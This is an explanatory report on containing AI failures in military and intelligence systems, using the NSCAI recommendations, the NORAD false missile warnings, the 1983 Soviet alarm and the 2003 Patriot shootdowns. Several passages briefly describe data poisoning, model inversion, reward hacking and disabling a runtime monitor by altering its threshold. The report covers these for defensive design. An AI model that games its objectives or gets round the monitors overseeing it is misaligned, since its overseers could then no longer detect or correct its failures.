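# Limiting the Consequences of AI Failures in Defence and Intelligence Systems

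## What it means to limit the consequences of an AI failure

Limiting the consequences of an AI failure means designing the rest of the system so that a wrong output from its AI component does little harm. Designers assume that the component will sometimes be wrong, and they focus on who or what receives a wrong output, whether anything detects it, and how far it travels before someone acts on it. In defence and intelligence, where AI programs label objects in imagery, sort reports and rank possible targets, an undetected mistake can lead to a strike on the wrong people.

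In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) recommended this approach to government agencies. Congress had created the fifteen-member commission through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, delivered on 1 March 2021, its task was to advise the President and Congress on developing AI for national security and defence. A month later Eric Horvitz, who had led the commission's work on ethics and responsible AI, and three co-authors published a longer account of the underlying engineering practices.

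*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) recommends that agencies build an overall architecture that monitors how components perform and handles errors when it detects anomalies. Architecture here means the arrangement of the parts: which program feeds which, what each may do with the data it receives, and where people can step in. The paper also recommends making AI components "self-protecting and self-checking" and stress-testing aggressively under the conditions of intended use. It adds that AI systems whose failure would have grave consequences should, "where technically feasible", either recover and repair themselves or stop quickly and switch to a simpler, reliable way of working.

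### From sensor to action

Most military and intelligence uses of AI fit somewhere in a four-step process. A sensor collects data. Analysis turns the data into a statement, such as "there is a rocket launcher at this crossroads". A person or a program makes a decision based on that statement, and the decision leads to an action, such as a strike, an alert or a report to a minister. Engineers call everything that uses a component's output *downstream* of it, including other software, analysts, commanders and weapons.

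Several links in the chain can be AI programs. In an example from Horvitz and colleagues, one program tracks and classifies objects, another uses its output to rank targets, and a tool then uses the ranking to match weapons to targets. The paper also treats the people who work in and around such a chain as part of the system.

Information about uncertainty can be lost when one program passes its results to another. A classifier (a program that assigns labels to what it finds in an image) may attach a score of 0.6 to the label "rocket launcher". If the ranking program reads only the label, it and the programs after it will treat a score of 0.6 the same as a score of 0.99.

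The chain also helps to show where a failure began and how far it went. A false missile warning begins at the sensor or in the analysis and does its worst harm only if commanders act on it. When a missile battery shoots down a friendly aircraft, the mistake has passed through every stage of the chain.

### Fault, error, failure and consequence

Engineers of dependable computers distinguish between faults, errors and failures because each offers a different place to intervene. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is an incorrect part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for years before producing one.

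Suppose a drone films a road at dawn and an image classifier labels the vehicles. The developers trained the classifier on clear pictures, which left it with a weakness that has done no harm so far. Then moisture fogs the lens. The fog is an external fault, and it can hurt the system only because of that weakness. As the picture blurs, the numbers that the classifier computes for a lorry carrying pipes drift towards those for a rocket launcher. These wrong numbers are the error. The failure occurs when the label "rocket launcher" appears on an analyst's map. The consequence is whatever follows from that label, which may be nothing if the analyst looks at the video and deletes the label.

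Avizienis and colleagues point out that many errors never become failures. When one does, the failure can spread to other systems. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes the sequence as a repeating chain, in which the failure of one system causes a fault in the next. The ranking program receives the false label as bad input, and the cycle begins again there.

Under the same definition, a service can also fail because its specification did not properly describe what the system was for, and this matters for machine learning. A contract might require the classifier to label 95 per cent of vehicles correctly in a set of clear test images. The classifier could meet that requirement and still fail over the foggy road.

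Heating the lens or training the classifier on foggy pictures prevents this failure. *Containment* is design that keeps one component's failure from causing harm further downstream, so it has to work when prevention fails, such as when the heater breaks. Avizienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences. In those terms, prevention mostly serves reliability, while containment serves safety. A classifier that shuts down whenever the light is poor would be unreliable but fairly safe. *Fault-Tolerant Avionics*, an engineering chapter on aircraft electronics, also treats confining the damage as a separate topic, between detecting an error and recovering from it.

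The case for containing failures predates current AI systems. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, a NASA tutorial, Torres-Pomales (2000) argued that engineers must plan for faults because nobody can produce error-free software. Machine learning strengthens the argument. Current AI systems are often brittle at the limits of their competence, and those limits are hard to predict, according to *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, NSCAI's summary of the seventh chapter of its final report. Horvitz and colleagues cite a remark by John Launchbury of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that machine learning is "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". Average accuracy over thousands of images gives a commander little assurance about the one image they are about to act on.

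Prevention is still necessary. If the lens fogs every morning, the drone spends every morning in its fallback, and the agency in effect gets only what the fallback can do.

### Attacks, accidents and combinations

The commission divided AI failures into intentional ones, which are caused by someone attacking the system, and unintentional ones. NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an earlier and shorter version of the practices, lists three kinds of attack. In data poisoning, the attacker contaminates the data a model learns from. In model inversion, the attacker uses careful queries to extract secret features of the model. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a model before it reaches the user. The commission expected adversaries to continue such attacks on national security systems.

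Unintentional failures occur without any action by an adversary. One type is reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the literal measure of success its designers set but defeats their purpose. Another is distributional shift, in which a system that passed its tests in one kind of environment cannot adapt to another. A fogged lens is a small example.

The distinction between accidents and attacks matters for containment because an attacker can choose when and how to make the system fail. A check that rejects blurred pictures can catch those taken in fog, but an attacker who knows about the check can paint a sharp, misleading pattern on a lorry roof, which will pass it. An attacker can also make two safeguards fail at once, which happens less often by chance. Model inversion may not change the output at all, so a check on outputs would miss it, and the defence has to be restricting who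 can query the model.

Unintentional failures can also arise when separately developed and tested systems interact, even if no single component is defective. Suppose that the drone's old classifier hardly ever gave a score above 0.8, so the designers of the ranking program treated anything above 0.8 as near certain. A new classifier is more accurate overall but gives scores of 0.9 freely. Each program passes its own tests, but the target list gets worse. Horvitz and colleagues describe how improving one model in a chain can degrade the behaviour of the whole. They also expect forces to connect their systems to those of allies at short notice, in combinations that no developer foresaw. Testing before deployment cannot cover such cases, so part of the assurance has to come from monitoring the combined system in use.

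### The recommendation applied to a fogged lens

A *runtime monitor* is a separate component that watches a system while it works and acts when the system goes outside set limits. For the drone, it could compare the classifier's behaviour this morning with its behaviour on earlier mornings. If the classifier usually finds forty vehicles an hour on this road, with scores around 0.9, the monitor could detect that the count drops to twelve and the scores vary widely as the fog thickens. Both changes suggest that the classifier is now processing pictures unlike the ones it was tuned for, though neither proves that any single label is wrong. Classifiers can give high scores to wrong labels, so a good monitor would also measure the sharpness of the picture. Horvitz and colleagues recommend detailed running records for this kind of comparison but acknowledge that these use bandwidth, computing and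 storage. A drone with a narrow radio link has little bandwidth available.

The monitor also needs protection. In two notes to its chapter summary, NSCAI warned that monitoring can create new opportunities for espionage and tampering, and that added sensors and instruments can create new vulnerabilities. Someone who can change the monitor's sharpness limit can disable the safeguard without touching the classifier, and anyone who can read the monitor's records can learn when the camera can't see clearly.

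Detecting an anomaly limits the damage only if the system then responds, which is why the recommendation pairs monitoring with error handling. When the monitor detects one, the system could withhold new labels from the ranking program, alert the analyst and mark every label since the last sharp picture as suspect. Labels already sent out are harder to withdraw, because the system must identify which map and list entries came from this camera in the past twenty minutes. That requires *provenance*, a record of where a piece of information came from and what people or programs did to it. The commission also wanted agencies to document the origin of training data and the dependencies between systems, which would help an engineer work out where to look.

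A *self-protecting component* validates its input before using it. The classifier, or a small program at its entrance, would reject pictures that are too blurred or dark or have an impossible time stamp. A *self-checking component* validates its output before passing it on. If the classifier labels one vehicle a lorry, a rocket launcher and a bus in three successive frames, at least two of the labels are wrong, and it should withhold all three. Such a check catches contradictory or absurd outputs but would miss a consistent error, such as a parked lorry labelled a rocket launcher in every frame.

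The drone's input check, output check and monitor may not work as three separate safeguards. If they all use the same badly chosen setting for how sharp a picture must be, a foggy picture will pass all of them. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once, and counting the safeguards does not reveal it.

Access limits contain other kinds of failure. Under the rule of *least privilege*, a user or program gets only the access that its task requires. The drone's classifier needs to read pictures and write labels. If it has no permission to edit the target list, it can't change the list directly, even if the camera lens fogs up or an intruder takes over the classifier.

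Stress testing has to show whether these safeguards work. Testers would deliberately fog the lens and try dust, ice, low sun and a failing radio link. Horvitz and colleagues place particular emphasis on the connections between systems, because combined systems often fail when conditions violate an assumption that nobody had challenged. For example, when the classifier stops, it sends the map an empty list of vehicles. If the map's designers took an empty list to mean an empty road, the safeguard itself would cause the map to show the road as empty when it may not be. Horvitz and colleagues also ask for tests of the fallback mechanisms, since a backup that nobody has ever switched on may not start.

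The recommendation for high-consequence systems includes two ways to respond to a failure. The first is recovery and repair, in which the heater clears the lens, the classifier passes a check on known pictures, and labelling resumes. The second begins with *fail-fast*, which means stopping immediately and visibly when an error is detected. The map would show "classifier off since 06:12" instead of stale labels. *Fail-over* then transfers the task to a backup, perhaps an infrared camera with its own classifier, since a second ordinary camera beside the first would fog as well.

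If there is no suitable backup, the system falls back to a *degraded mode*, a simpler and more reliable way of working. For example, analysts could watch the video without the classifier's labels. Avizienis and colleagues define a degraded mode as one that still offers a subset of the needed services, but the missing part can be large. An analyst who covers ten feeds with the classifier's help might manage only two without it, leaving eight roads unwatched.

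The qualifier "where technically feasible" applies to the provisions on recovery, fail-fast and fail-over, but not to those on monitoring and checking. The commission's summary of its chapter ends with stress testing and omits the fallback. Caution about requiring a fallback is reasonable because some systems have no harmless way to stop. A missile-defence battery that shuts down during an attack, for example, leaves people unprotected. But the qualifier allows the most latitude where a fallback is hardest to build, which may include some of the most dangerous systems. Elsewhere in the paper, Horvitz and colleagues write that doubts about the feasibility of design requirements "may trigger a review" of whether the system should use AI at all. A firmer rule would have required that review for any high-consequence system without a workable fallback.

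### Limits, fallbacks and how much is enough

The recommendation lists the parts of an architecture for containing failures but does not specify their settings. Someone must still decide, for example, how blurred an image can be before the classifier stops. Horvitz and colleagues argue that such thresholds involve value judgements. In their medical example, lowering the probability of illness at which a system recommends treatment means treating more healthy people, while raising it means missing more sick ones.

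A standard calculation from decision theory shows when the drone's classifier should stop. Let *p* be the probability that fog has made the labels untrustworthy, *M* the harm of carrying on when it has, and *S* the harm of stopping when it has not. Stopping is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *S*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *S* / (*S* + *M*). If carrying on with bad labels is 99 times as harmful as a needless stop, the classifier should stop when *p* exceeds one per cent. If it is only three times as harmful, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. The difficulty is in setting *M* and *S*, because an engineer, a commander with troops on that road and a lawyer concerned with civilian deaths could each defend a different ratio.

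Horvitz and colleagues ask agencies to document acceptable rates of false alarms and misses, to have "appropriate experts/authorities" review them, and to set hard limits that rule out certain outcomes. They do not say which office makes the final decision. They also want organisations to be able to adapt the controls to the context. This flexibility is useful because a limit that suits a quiet border may be far too cautious in a battle, but it also means that people under pressure can loosen a safeguard when they most want the machine's answer.

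A related problem is that the usual fallback is a person. NSCAI noted that people both over-trust and under-trust machines, depending on the context. Over-trust includes *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An analyst who has accepted correct labels for six months is poorly prepared to doubt the next one, and will be out of practice at working from raw video when the classifier stops. Frequent false alarms cause under-trust, and an analyst who sees them every morning will start to ignore the monitor. A person is a dependable fallback only with training, time and a view of the original data, and the agency has to pay for all of these before anything goes wrong.

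The commission came close to asking how much containment is enough when it asked, "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" It answered that users must judge for themselves in the given circumstances, and acknowledged that agencies lacked common metrics for whether an AI system would perform as intended. The older engineering literature gives no number either. Avizienis and colleagues define a dependable system as one that avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable", and the specification has to state what is acceptable. For the drone, an official would have to write down how many hours a month the road may go unwatched in return for one fewer rocket launcher wrongly marked on the map.

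## False missile warnings at NORAD, 1979 and 1980

The computers that falsely warned of Soviet missile attacks on the United States in 1979 and 1980 contained no AI. The false alarms are relevant here because investigators recorded in unusual detail how people and equipment contained them: which part failed, which forces reacted, how the officers on duty could tell that no missiles were coming, and what engineers changed afterwards.

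The warnings came from the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command with its computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Senators Hart and Goldwater reported on the June 1980 alarms to the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). In May 1981, Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), published a review titled *NORAD's Missile Warning System*.

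### Two kinds of sensor

NORAD used two kinds of sensor that detect different physical effects. Satellites pick up the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, while ground radars track the missile itself. Engineers call this *dual phenomenology*, and its rule is that officers should not believe in an attack until both kinds of sensor indicate one. Hart and Goldwater called it a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the warning system.

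The rule works because the two kinds of sensor give false alarms for different reasons. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and generated an attack report, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo reported an old rocket body, about to fall out of orbit, as a missile launch. Neither object had a burning motor for a satellite to detect. Satellites react to natural events in the atmosphere and on the ground that resemble a rocket's exhaust, but these events produce no missile for a radar to track.

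Waiting for a second sensor to confirm an attack leaves less time to respond. An intercontinental missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and radars would confirm it several minutes after satellites detected the launch. A missile from a submarine could arrive sooner. Commanders therefore took some precautions before they had confirmation. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, had instructed its duty officer to alert bomber and tanker crews at any indication of an attack. Crews who had started their engines could switch them off again if the warning proved false.

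Officers assessed doubtful signals by conference call. The first stage, a missile display conference, linked the duty officers at NORAD, SAC, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and an alternate centre in Maryland. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had convened one by the time Hart and Goldwater reported.

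In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about signals that might have meant a threat to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Sensors sensitive enough to detect every launch will also detect many other things.

Threat assessment conferences were rare, with GAO listing five between October 1979 and June 1980. The old rocket body caused one. A Soviet exercise caused another in March 1980, when one of four training missiles appeared to be heading for the United States. The other three began with faults in NORAD's own computers and communications equipment, downstream of the sensors. Comparing satellite and radar data can't expose such a fault unless someone can still see the sensors' original data.

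### Test data on the live system, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles by the National Security Archive's count. GAO traced the alarm to test data that had accidentally entered the live warning computers. The declassified record leaves the cause less certain than early press reports, which blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape. Software simulating a Soviet attack was running on NORAD's main computers as part of a test, and its output somehow reached the live display. NORAD could not reproduce the failure, and its commander later wrote that he was not sure whether a person, a computer or both had erred.

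The underlying weakness was that NORAD tested software on the same system it used to watch for missiles. Its staff had recognised the problem and asked for a separate test computer, but NORAD officers told Hart that the request failed for "lack of funds".

The false picture appeared on the screens at SAC and the Pentagon at the same time. NORAD launched ten fighters. The president's airborne command post, an aircraft from which he could direct forces in a nuclear war, took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, intercontinental missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Six minutes later the satellites had not confirmed any incoming missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation. NORAD officers, defending their own conduct, told Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false alarm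 almost from the outset, but the fighters and the command post had taken off anyway.

The date of one well-known incident is uncertain. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that a military assistant, William Odom, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call President Carter, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dated the incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, but Gates's explanation that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer fits November.

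The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter about the alarm, calling the error "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters later asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and put their own on alert, setting off a chain reaction, and a US defence official would not rule it out. American officers could check that no Soviet missiles were coming, but Soviet officers could not learn from those checks why American aircraft were taking off.

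### A faulty chip and a badly designed message, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC staff telephoned NORAD, where officers saw no launches. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft and had them start their engines.

The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Soon SAC's screen showed intercontinental missiles, and a little later the Pentagon's showed submarine missiles. The duty officer there called a display conference and then a threat assessment conference, partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. In response, the airborne command post of US forces in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was under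 way, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, they had noticed that the sensors had detected no missiles, that the numbers didn't fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and that SAC and the Pentagon were seeing different things. They could tell that the sensors had detected nothing because the satellites and one type of radar sent data directly to all four command posts as well as through NORAD, and the false indications had all arrived on the line from NORAD.

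The cause was a 46-cent chip in a multiplexer, a device that put the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. To check that the lines to those posts were working, NORAD continuously sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. The failing chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos, so 000 might become 002 in one message and 200 in another.

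The message's design made this fault far more serious than it needed to be, because a single wrong digit could turn a line test into a report of an attack. NORAD had no automatic check of the outgoing message against the data behind it, and its officers, who were best placed to spot the mistake, had no display of what they were sending.

On 6 June NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and at 3:38 p.m. the false warnings returned. SAC crews started their engines again. GAO counted this as a fifth threat assessment conference, but Hart and Goldwater listed only four, leaving out 6 June. A White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), supports the senators' count. It reports that staff kept the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference and that the president's airborne command post did not move.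 After this alarm, NORAD switched to its backup computer.

Testing did not confirm this diagnosis. In July, Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

### What NORAD changed

After the November 1979 failure, NORAD built a $16 million test facility away from Cheyenne Mountain. The facility performed the same functions as the live system but was electrically separate from it. Officials approved it in under two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, and it began operating in September 1980. GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not recur, because engineers no longer tested on the live system.

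In response to the June failure, NORAD replaced the imitation attack warnings on its lines with ordinary communications tests, so that a corrupted test would no longer look like a warning. New programs traced each message through its preparation to check that the output matched the input. A new display showed NORAD's officers what the other command posts were receiving. An alarm sounded when a real warning went out, and only NORAD's commander could release one.

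Engineers also added a *cyclic redundancy check*. The sender calculates a short number from the contents of a message and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If a chip changes a zero to a two in between, the two results will almost certainly differ and the receiver can reject the message. The check can't detect data that were already false when the sender calculated the number, so it would not have caught the simulated attack of November 1979.

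The duty officer at SAC had previously alerted the bombers on any indication of an attack. Under most conditions, he now first had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors.

Hart and Goldwater judged that the total system had worked, because people had correctly evaluated the machine's mistake and prevented any irrevocable reaction. But the officers were fortunate that the false data was easy to doubt, because it consisted of random numbers that differed between command posts. If a fault had sent every post the same plausible attack, they would have lost two of their three grounds for suspicion and had only the direct sensor lines left. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose critique the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the same alarms could have gone much worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The senators also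 asked whether the controllers could have coped with a real attack that began amid stray data.

They also recommended separating the job of judging whether an attack was under way from the job of responding to it. This extends independent checks from equipment to people, since a commander whose bombers are at risk has his own reasons to believe a warning.

In 1985 GAO told Congress that NORAD had addressed the known causes of false warnings but that false events "have not stopped". It also objected that NORAD's computers did not process data in the same way as those at other command posts. Such differences can expose an error in one system, but during a real attack they could also leave commanders disagreeing about which system was right.

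### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

The best-known Soviet false alarm, described in Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), came from the sensors and their software. On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported several missiles launched from the United States. A computer generated the alarm and sent it up the chain of command automatically. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, which seemed to be working. But the satellites' visual picture showed no launch, and he reported the alarm as false. He also reasoned that a real American attack would involve more than a handful of missiles, and he knew that the system was new and unreliable. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

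Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated", although popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Higher command centres would probably have recognised the error without him, and Soviet procedure did not call for a launch on satellite data alone. At most, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command, which connected the launch system but did not order a launch, and then waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. This was a very demanding form of the two-sensor rule, and it depended on a force that could survive a first strike. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed nuclear use on reliable data that missiles are on their way, although Podvig doubts that this has become the preferred option.

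Podvig also describes a Soviet false alarm similar to NORAD's in November. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his main computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed an attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. An army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the projected impact.

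### Why independence matters more than the number of checks

A calculation with assumed numbers shows how much a shared cause can cost. Suppose that two warning systems each give one false alarm a month, lasting ten minutes, at random and independently of each other. An alarm in the second system overlaps one in the first if it starts within ten minutes before or after it, which makes a window of 20 minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes. The expected number of overlaps in a year is therefore

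2 × 12 × 12 × 10 / 525,600 ≈ 0.0055,

or one in about 180 years.

Suppose that one per cent of the first system's alarms have a cause that also triggers the second, such as a false entry in a database that both use. At 12 alarms a year, that is 0.12 joint false alarms a year, or about one every eight years. Most of the protection is lost, even though the two systems still look independent in 99 alarms out of 100.

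A third system would seem to be the obvious remedy.

| Arrangement | All systems give a false alarm together about once in |
|---|---|
| Two systems, fully independent | 180 years |
| Two systems, 1% of alarms from a shared cause | 8 years |
| Two systems, 0.1% of alarms from a shared cause | 57 years |
| Three systems, fully independent | 530,000 years |
| Three systems, 1% of alarms from a cause shared by all | 8 years |

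If the shared cause affects all three systems, the third adds almost nothing. Cutting the shared causes by 90% helps far more. An agency that can afford only one should usually search for what its existing checks have in common rather than add another check.

The percentage of false alarms that come from shared causes is hard to measure. In this example, shared causes become the main source of joint false alarms once they cause more than about one alarm in 2,200. At one alarm a month, a single system would take over 180 years to produce 2,200 alarms, so operators can't estimate the percentage from experience. They have to trace the connections between the systems and look for common software, data, power supplies and message lines. The calculation also assumes that alarms come at random times, but in a crisis, nervous operators and unusual military activity could affect every system at once.

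### AI in nuclear warning and command

The United States is modernising its nuclear command, control and communications. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an analysis for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that existing early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) that the integration of AI into nuclear systems has begun before the safety and security frameworks to manage it exist. It urges every nuclear-armed country to carry out a fail-safe review, searching its own systems for ways they could lead to accidental or mistaken use of nuclear weapons.

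US policy on human control predates much of this work. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The review is executive policy, which a later administration can change. Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, making it statutory policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action.

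In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi endorsed the principle that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Experts from both countries have since tried to make that principle more specific. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a ban on AI systems autonomously attacking nuclear command networks, a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (September 2026). He argued that without a shared definition, the two governments could use the same words for very different degrees of automation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command systems. The country under attack might be unable to tell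 whether the attack was ordered or caused by a malfunction, and might have only minutes to decide. Neither government had officially endorsed the proposals when they appeared.

People kept control over launch throughout the false warnings at NORAD, and the danger came from the false information on their screens. A promise that a human will make the final decision gives limited protection if that person has false information and ten minutes to act on it. The American phrase "informing and executing" at least covers the supply of information, while the principle that Biden and Xi endorsed concerns only the decision.

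AI could plausibly improve that information. The command posts held thousands of conferences in 18 months over signals that proved harmless, and a program that sorted such signals faster would leave officers more of the 30 minutes for the doubtful ones. On 3 June 1980, a model trained to recognize missile launches could have flagged the random numbers within seconds, perhaps before the bomber crews reached their aircraft. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks.

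The counterargument is that AI systems may not provide independent checks. If one AI program combines satellite and radar data into a single assessment, it plays the same role as NORAD's computers did in 1979, and its errors can look like agreement between the sensors. Using two separate programs may not solve the problem. No country has recordings of a real mass nuclear attack, so developers would have to train both programs largely on tests and simulations. If both learned from the same simulation, they could share its mistakes, and a diagram of the equipment would not show the connection.

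A better program could also weaken the human check. Podvig lists the low reliability of Soviet equipment among the factors that reduced the danger, because operators expected malfunctions and treated alarms with suspicion. A more accurate AI system would encourage automation bias, which Petrov's unreliable satellites did not. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?* reaches the related conclusion that new technology can make non-nuclear command systems more resilient but also creates new dependencies, and that over-reliance on automated tools may erode professional judgement.

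Much therefore depends on where designers put the AI. A program that ranks satellite signals while conventional software handles the radar data leaves the two paths largely separate. A program that only tells officers a warning looks inconsistent also keeps them largely separate, provided it can't suppress the warning, which might be real. Replacing the separate sensor displays with one combined confidence score would be much worse, because the officers of June 1980 found the error by comparing separate displays. A fail-safe review could test for this problem by feeding a false launch into the satellite data but not the radar data, then checking whether the officers at every command post can still see that the two disagree.

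## Patriot missiles that shot down friendly aircraft, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The battery crew's screen had shown an enemy missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide and a radio link to a neighbouring battery, whereas the officers who dealt with NORAD's false warnings had several minutes, separate lines to the sensors and colleagues on the telephone. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar.

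Patriot is an air and missile defence system with a radar, a control station for the crew and several launchers. In 2003 it used fixed rules rather than machine learning. But like newer AI systems, it labelled objects and acted on the labels or prompted people to act on them.

Most public information about the Tornado shootdown comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war but published only a short summary of its classified report. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is by an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's study of how crews had used its automation.

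### Who has to act before a missile leaves the launcher

In *semi-automatic* engagement mode, Patriot's computer identifies and ranks threats but fires only if a crew member authorises it. In *automatic* mode, it fires at anything that meets its criteria unless a crew member stops it. The two modes differ most when the crew is confused, distracted or slow. If the computer misidentifies a friendly aircraft as a threat and the crew doesn't act, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode but launches in automatic mode. However, a crew that fails to act in semi-automatic mode may also let a real missile through.

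Commanders can also restrict firing by order. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct command. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at targets they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Commanders can also put the launchers on standby, which prevents them from firing in any mode.

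In Iraq, the restriction on Patriot was stricter on paper than any of these. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. But the ban on shooting at aircraft depended on the computer's labels, so it no longer protected an aircraft once the computer had labelled it as a missile.

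Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war the Army would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded skies. When the Army deployed it in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army came to trust it despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that an Army manual had made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

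### How six safeguards failed the Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on missiles from around the world. The RAF inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

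Patriot then checked the aircraft using IFF ("identification friend or foe"), in which a ground station sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. The battery could send the encrypted signal, called Mode 4, but the Tornado did not reply. The inquiry concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that might have given no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the Mode 4 equipment before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the flight. The battery could not use the simpler, unencrypted Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes.

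The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading towards them and received no friendly reply. They could not see the wider air picture because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They followed their rules for self-defence and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet.

| Safeguard | Why it failed | What could have made it hold |
|---|---|---|
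| Criteria for labelling missiles | They were broad enough to include a descending Tornado | Criteria based on Iraq's known missiles |
| Encrypted IFF | The transponder had a fault unknown to the aircrew | A radio check after take-off and a reliable cockpit warning |
| Unencrypted IFF | The battery had not loaded the codes | A way to deliver codes without the missing equipment |
| Wider air picture | The battery lacked its own data link | Waiting for the equipment, or tighter firing rules until it came |
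| Crew's judgement | Training taught crews to fire early and trust the system | Practice with false alarms |
| Return routes | Planners did not allow for the Patriots' positions and arcs of fire | Joint planning of routes and battery sites |

The safeguards were less independent than they appear in the table. The computer labelled the aircraft as a missile partly because there was no IFF reply, and the missing reply then looked to the crew like separate evidence that the label was right. The missing communications equipment deprived the crew of the air picture and, the inquiry thought, may also have made it harder to get the Mode 1 codes. Common-cause failures like these also made extra warning systems less useful in the NORAD calculation.

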